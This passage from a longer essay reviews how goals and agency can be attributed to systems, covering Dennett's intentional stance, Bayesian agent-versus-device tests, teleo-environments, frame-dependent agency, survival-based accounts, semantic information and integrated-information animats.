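Records are harder to separate from the other conditions. None of the five worlds has records like footprints without both regularity and some form of dissipation. In Life, a surface can become blank because the law destroys its old traces rather than moving them elsewhere. This makes blank surfaces easy to produce but erases some of the past completely.

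## Whether goals are in the system or in the description

In the Game of Life, we know the rule and can see every cell, but we can't determine from this what a pattern's goal is, or whether it has one. We could say that the eater, which destroys gliders, aims to remove them, that it aims to keep its own shape, or that it has no goal and only follows the rule, and all three descriptions fit everything it does.

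### A goal for every behaviour

Every trajectory hits some target if an observer can choose the target afterwards. Similarly, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal in some imagined environment. They construct an environment in which the system permanently loses all chance of success if it ever departs from its policy.

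Suppose a broken thermostat keeps the heater on whatever the temperature, and a coin toss decides each minute whether the thermostat reads "cold" or "warm". Each minute there is also a 1/2 chance of a prize, as long as the heater has never been off. The goal is to win at least one prize. The broken thermostat eventually wins one with probability 1, but a policy that first turns the heater off in the third minute wins one with probability only 3/4. The same construction works for a working thermostat if prizes instead require that the heater has always been on exactly when the reading was "cold".

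A policy that acts at random can be optimal, but then the fixed policies it mixes must do equally well, so it is never the only optimal one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites an observation by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that if the reward is always zero, every behaviour is optimal.

The prize-world goal explains nothing, because we have to know the whole policy before we can state the goal. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* gives an example of a more useful goal. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. Fulda uses "persistence" for the ability to stay on course despite disturbances, and "plasticity" for the ability to change course because of them. "Catching the gazelle" is a short description that lets us work out the cheetah's turns, even in chases nobody has watched.

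A non-trivial goal must give the right response to every possible observation, and we must be able to state it without listing those responses. The first condition is not enough because a policy already specifies all the responses, so the prize-world goal meets it too. A goal is more informative still if we can use it to predict what the system would do if its actions had different effects, as in Kenton and colleagues' test.

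### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we use what it was built to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well.

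*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with three examples based on Dennett's. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is one of AlphaGo's neural networks, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

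Dennett could regard beliefs and desires as real patterns because how well a stance predicts is not up to us, even though we choose which stance to take.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They consider two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, a rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually chooses the best action for reaching it. With equal initial probabilities for the two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

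P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions, given the system's observations, averaged over all the agents under consideration. M_d is the same average over devices.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible fixed tables of responses.

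Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a straight corridor towards the only balloon ahead. Under the device hypothesis, the first step has probability 1/4 and each repetition makes the next more likely, so the whole path has probability 1/4 × 2/5 × … × 10/13, or about 0.0035. Under the agent hypothesis, the balloon ahead is the goal with probability 1/4, and the steps towards it have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which gives 1/44, or about 0.023, in total. The triangle is therefore an agent with probability 0.87. Corners on the way to the balloon would raise this probability further, because each new situation needs its own entry in the device's table, while the agent's goal stays the same.

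The table gives the odds implied by some of Orseau and colleagues' results.

| Path | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of the necessary 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Towards magenta, then to green, if agents can't change goals | Device | 10¹² to 1 |
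| The same path, if agents can change goals | Agent | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

A clumsy agent can still be recognizable as an agent, since the slow route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one. But the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. Allowing agents to change goals reverses the result for one path. When the triangle moves at random, both hypotheses do slightly worse than assuming that all four moves are always equally likely, so "device" wins only because the comparison has no third option. The method also classifies a triangle that follows the walls as a device, although one might say that its goal is to avoid walls, which isn't on the list of goals.

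Orseau and colleagues also consider including every device that a computer could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. But a program containing a goal and a planner is then a device too. Describing an agent as a device never takes much more than the fixed length of the planner, so the two hypotheses become hard to separate. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so this could make everything look like an agent unless the observer also gives less weight to agents. The boundary between agents and devices therefore depends partly on how the observer accounts for computation.

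### Attributing goals and beliefs together

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer knows the system's inputs and outputs, and in their experiments the agent knows the grid. In general, we can't infer a goal from behaviour without assuming something about beliefs. Suppose a caretaker turns the heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees and off whenever it is above. She may want the room at 20 degrees and believe that the heater warms it, or she may want it as far from 20 degrees as possible and believe that the heater cools it.

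McGregor and colleagues therefore attribute goals and beliefs together, through what they call a teleo-environment. This is an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, sends back observations, and produces a success signal that the system doesn't see. The goal is to maximize the probability that success happens at least once. If the system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, they consider it permissible to attribute the corresponding goals and beliefs to the system.

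The imagined environment can differ from the real one because it represents what the system supposedly believes, and beliefs can be false. If someone has secretly disconnected the heater, the caretaker's switch no longer affects the room, but her behaviour still makes sense as an attempt to warm a room with a working heater. If we could only use the real room, we couldn't explain her behaviour as a mistake. Work on Friston's free energy principle, by contrast, tends to look for a single preferred set of beliefs related to the system's actual or typical surroundings.

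The attributed beliefs can change in an unexpected way. Suppose someone wants at least one message to reach a friend. The first message arrives with probability 0.9. If it arrives, the friend stays at home, and otherwise the friend goes to the office. The sender doesn't find out whether it arrived and can send a second message to only one place. She should send it to the office, even though the friend is probably at home, because the second message matters only if the first one failed.

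She acts as if she were certain the first message had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the imagined environment by taking account of what the system has observed and assuming it hasn't yet succeeded. They call this "value-laden filtering". Alternatively, the observer can attribute an environment in which success can happen only once, and then use ordinary Bayesian updating. In that case, the sender assigns probability 0.9 to her friend being at home but sees no further value in a message there. She behaves the same way in both cases, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which belief she has.

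McGregor and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength, but they acknowledge that their framework gives no basis for preferring one permissible attribution to another. For the broken thermostat, the prize world is as permissible as any other. The framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that considering limits on memory and computation may help to include it.

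Their result also challenges Orseau and colleagues' method. If every non-random policy is optimal for some goal and environment, being optimal for something can't distinguish agents from devices. Orseau and colleagues' experiments avoid this by fixing the environment and allowing only four goals, so their results depend on whether those goals were a reasonable choice.

### Four properties that depend on a frame

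Abel and colleagues argue that we can only say whether something is an agent relative to a frame. They give an agent four properties, taken largely from earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A frame is the set of choices we make to decide whether a system has each property. Abel and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary. Their arguments are stronger for some of the four properties than for others.

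Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. This shows that we could ask the question about several systems, but it may still have a definite answer for each one. They recognize that the boundary may be a special case for this reason, and they don't rest their argument on it alone.

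Whether a system is the source of its actions is a more serious problem. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' causal test to make this distinction precise. The test's result depends on which variables we include, as it did for the mouse and the cheese, but those variables must be able to vary independently.

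Abel and colleagues point out that even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and conclude that we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. This follows if behaviour is our only evidence, but they also note that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". We can find out more by changing the effects of a system's actions. Once someone tells the caretaker that the heater does heat the room, she will carry on as before if she wants 20 degrees, and reverse her rule if she wants to avoid that temperature.

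The argument about adaptation seems weakest. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder, but the rule it follows doesn't change with experience. Abel and colleagues take this to mean that the thermostat is adaptive in one frame and not in another. We could equally say that "adaptive" has two meanings, because both facts about the thermostat are true in any frame and the only choice is which of them the word refers to.

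Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later. They make a good case that we have to choose a frame before we can call something an agent. The claim that the choice is arbitrary needs a separate argument, since some frames might be better than others. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could guide the choice.

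### Goals that come from staying alive

Some biologists and philosophers think that organisms have goals of their own, whether or not an observer finds it useful to describe them that way. According to the organizational account, which Fulda attributes mainly to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, a living cell consists of parts that produce and maintain one another. The cell's goal is to keep this organization going, because it would stop existing without it. For example, a bacterium's flagellum (the tail that drives it) helps maintain the cell by moving it towards food, and the cell in turn maintains the flagellum. A thermostat has a goal only because somebody designed it to have one. A flame sustains itself for a while but lacks this organization, so it has no goal.

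Fulda objects that the account identifies the wrong goals. An animal may try to catch an insect and fail without dying, so catching the insect is a goal even though survival doesn't depend on it. Being necessary for survival is also different from being a means to a goal, since knowing that a behavior was necessary doesn't let us infer what the animal would have done if the insect had flown the other way.

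On a rival ecological account, associated with Denis Walsh, a goal is an end that a system tends to reach by adjusting its responses to the opportunities and obstacles around it. This explains the animal's changes of direction, but it defines goals, responses and opportunities in terms of one another and does not explain what produces them.

Fulda combines the two accounts by comparing agency to viscosity. Honey and milk are made of different molecules, but both resist flowing, and physicists can describe this resistance without mentioning the molecules. Goals could similarly be real features of a system's large-scale behaviour without being separate parts inside the system. In a cell, the internal organization would explain how that behaviour comes about.

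### Measuring what information is for

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, also start from survival, but look for the information a system needs to survive. They measure viability, meaning how well a system keeps itself in existence, by the negative of its entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms are alive, so a bacterium with high entropy is unlikely to be alive.

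One way to test whether a system's information affects its viability is to compare two cases. In the first, the system and its surroundings start out with their actual correlations. In the second, the same systems and surroundings start out paired at random. The value of the information is how much lower viability is in the second case after a chosen time.

If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have crumbled a year later. A hurricane moved to another warm sea with cool air above it is also about as likely to last the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we put it in a different forest, because it no longer knows where the food is.

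Kolchinsky and Wolpert work through an example with five places in a row. An organism starts in the middle, and the food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The organism knows where the food is, so it starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food. It moves towards the food and eats once it is at most one place away.

Some of this information is useless, because the organism can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in the middle. These possibilities have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the useful part is

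−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.37 bits.

If we scramble all the information, the food is at one of the ends two times in five, and in three-fifths of those cases the organism heads for a place too far from it, so roughly a quarter of the organisms starve. There are many more ways to be dead than alive, so viability falls a lot, by about 22.1 bits after five steps.

In a second version, the organism moves away from where it believes the food is. It still has 1.37 bits of information that affect its survival, but their value is −13.7 bits, because it would live longer without them.

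Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of this meaningful information. They leave the exact measure open. The choice matters for the second organism, which is as much an agent as the first if we count meaningful bits, but not if we count their value.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of viability. They argue that this is less of a problem than choosing a utility function, because viability applies to any physical system and an agent usually has to keep existing to achieve anything. Negative entropy is still a crude measure of viability, since both a rhinoceros and a human have low entropy. The scientist must also choose a boundary, a length of time and a range of starting states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing whatever maximizes the meaningful information, which might find agents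 automatically, but they haven't tried it.

Their measure also leaves out goals other than survival. A thermostat's information about the room doesn't help it survive, so it would score about zero however well it controlled the temperature. The measure has a similar problem with a bee that dies defending its hive, unless we draw the boundary around the hive.

### Two animats with the same behaviour

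Another argument that goals belong to the system is based on its internal structure. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes a simulation in which small artificial organisms, or animats, evolved to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each animat had two sensors, two motors and up to four internal elements, with no connections at the start. After 60,000 generations, animats in 13 of 50 separate populations did the task perfectly. In 6 of these 13, the connections included loops.

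Albantakis compares two of the successful designs. In one, signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two internal elements also affect each other. Both animats perform the task perfectly, and the description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits both. Some biologists would say they have the same goal, because the same selection produced them. On this view, a frog's response to small dark spots is about flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch them.

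Albantakis disagrees. She says that a goal can matter to a system only if the system is a single thing in its own right, separate from its surroundings. She tests this with Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory. Φ is roughly the least information about its own past and future states that a system can lose when we divide it into parts. It is zero for the animat without loops, because some of its parts affect others without being affected in return. It is greater than zero for the pair of elements that affect each other. Albantakis concludes that we can't infer agency from a system's behaviour, which matters less than what the system is.

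The experiment shows that different structures can produce the same success, but not that the animat with the loop has a goal and the other lacks one. That conclusion depends on accepting Φ as the test of what counts as a single thing, and Albantakis says that even the animat with the loop is far from having goals of its own. Someone also has to specify the elements and the time step before calculating Φ. Loops may still be useful in practice. In a harder task with four block sizes, the animats evolved more integrated structures, which Albantakis attributes to their needing more memory with a limited number of elements.

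### Does relative mean arbitrary?

A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at zero kilometres per hour relative to the train and 100 relative to the ground. Each speed is correct in its own frame, and a simple rule converts between frames. Judgments about agency can also be right or wrong once we have chosen a frame. Given Orseau and colleagues' hypotheses, a triangle that runs in circles is much better described as a device, whatever the observer prefers. Similarly, the matrix of a Cartesian frame determines what the agent can ensure. But nobody has found a general rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another.

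We can also compare frames by how well they predict. If we infer a goal from the first half of a chase, "catching the gazelle" will predict the second half well. A prize-world goal won't help, because many different prize worlds fit the first half perfectly but imply different second halves. Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows that past success can't guarantee later success, but this is a problem for all scientific descriptions, not just for goals.

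In the accounts that place goals in the system, survival or internal structure settles which goals count, but someone must still choose a boundary, a timescale or a set of elements.

Whether we describe a system as having a goal matters more for some systems than for others. Descriptions of a thermostat with and without a goal are about equally short and make the same predictions, so there may be no further fact about which is correct. A description of a cheetah that didn't mention a goal would have to list a vast number of responses, so there is much better reason to say that the cheetah has one.
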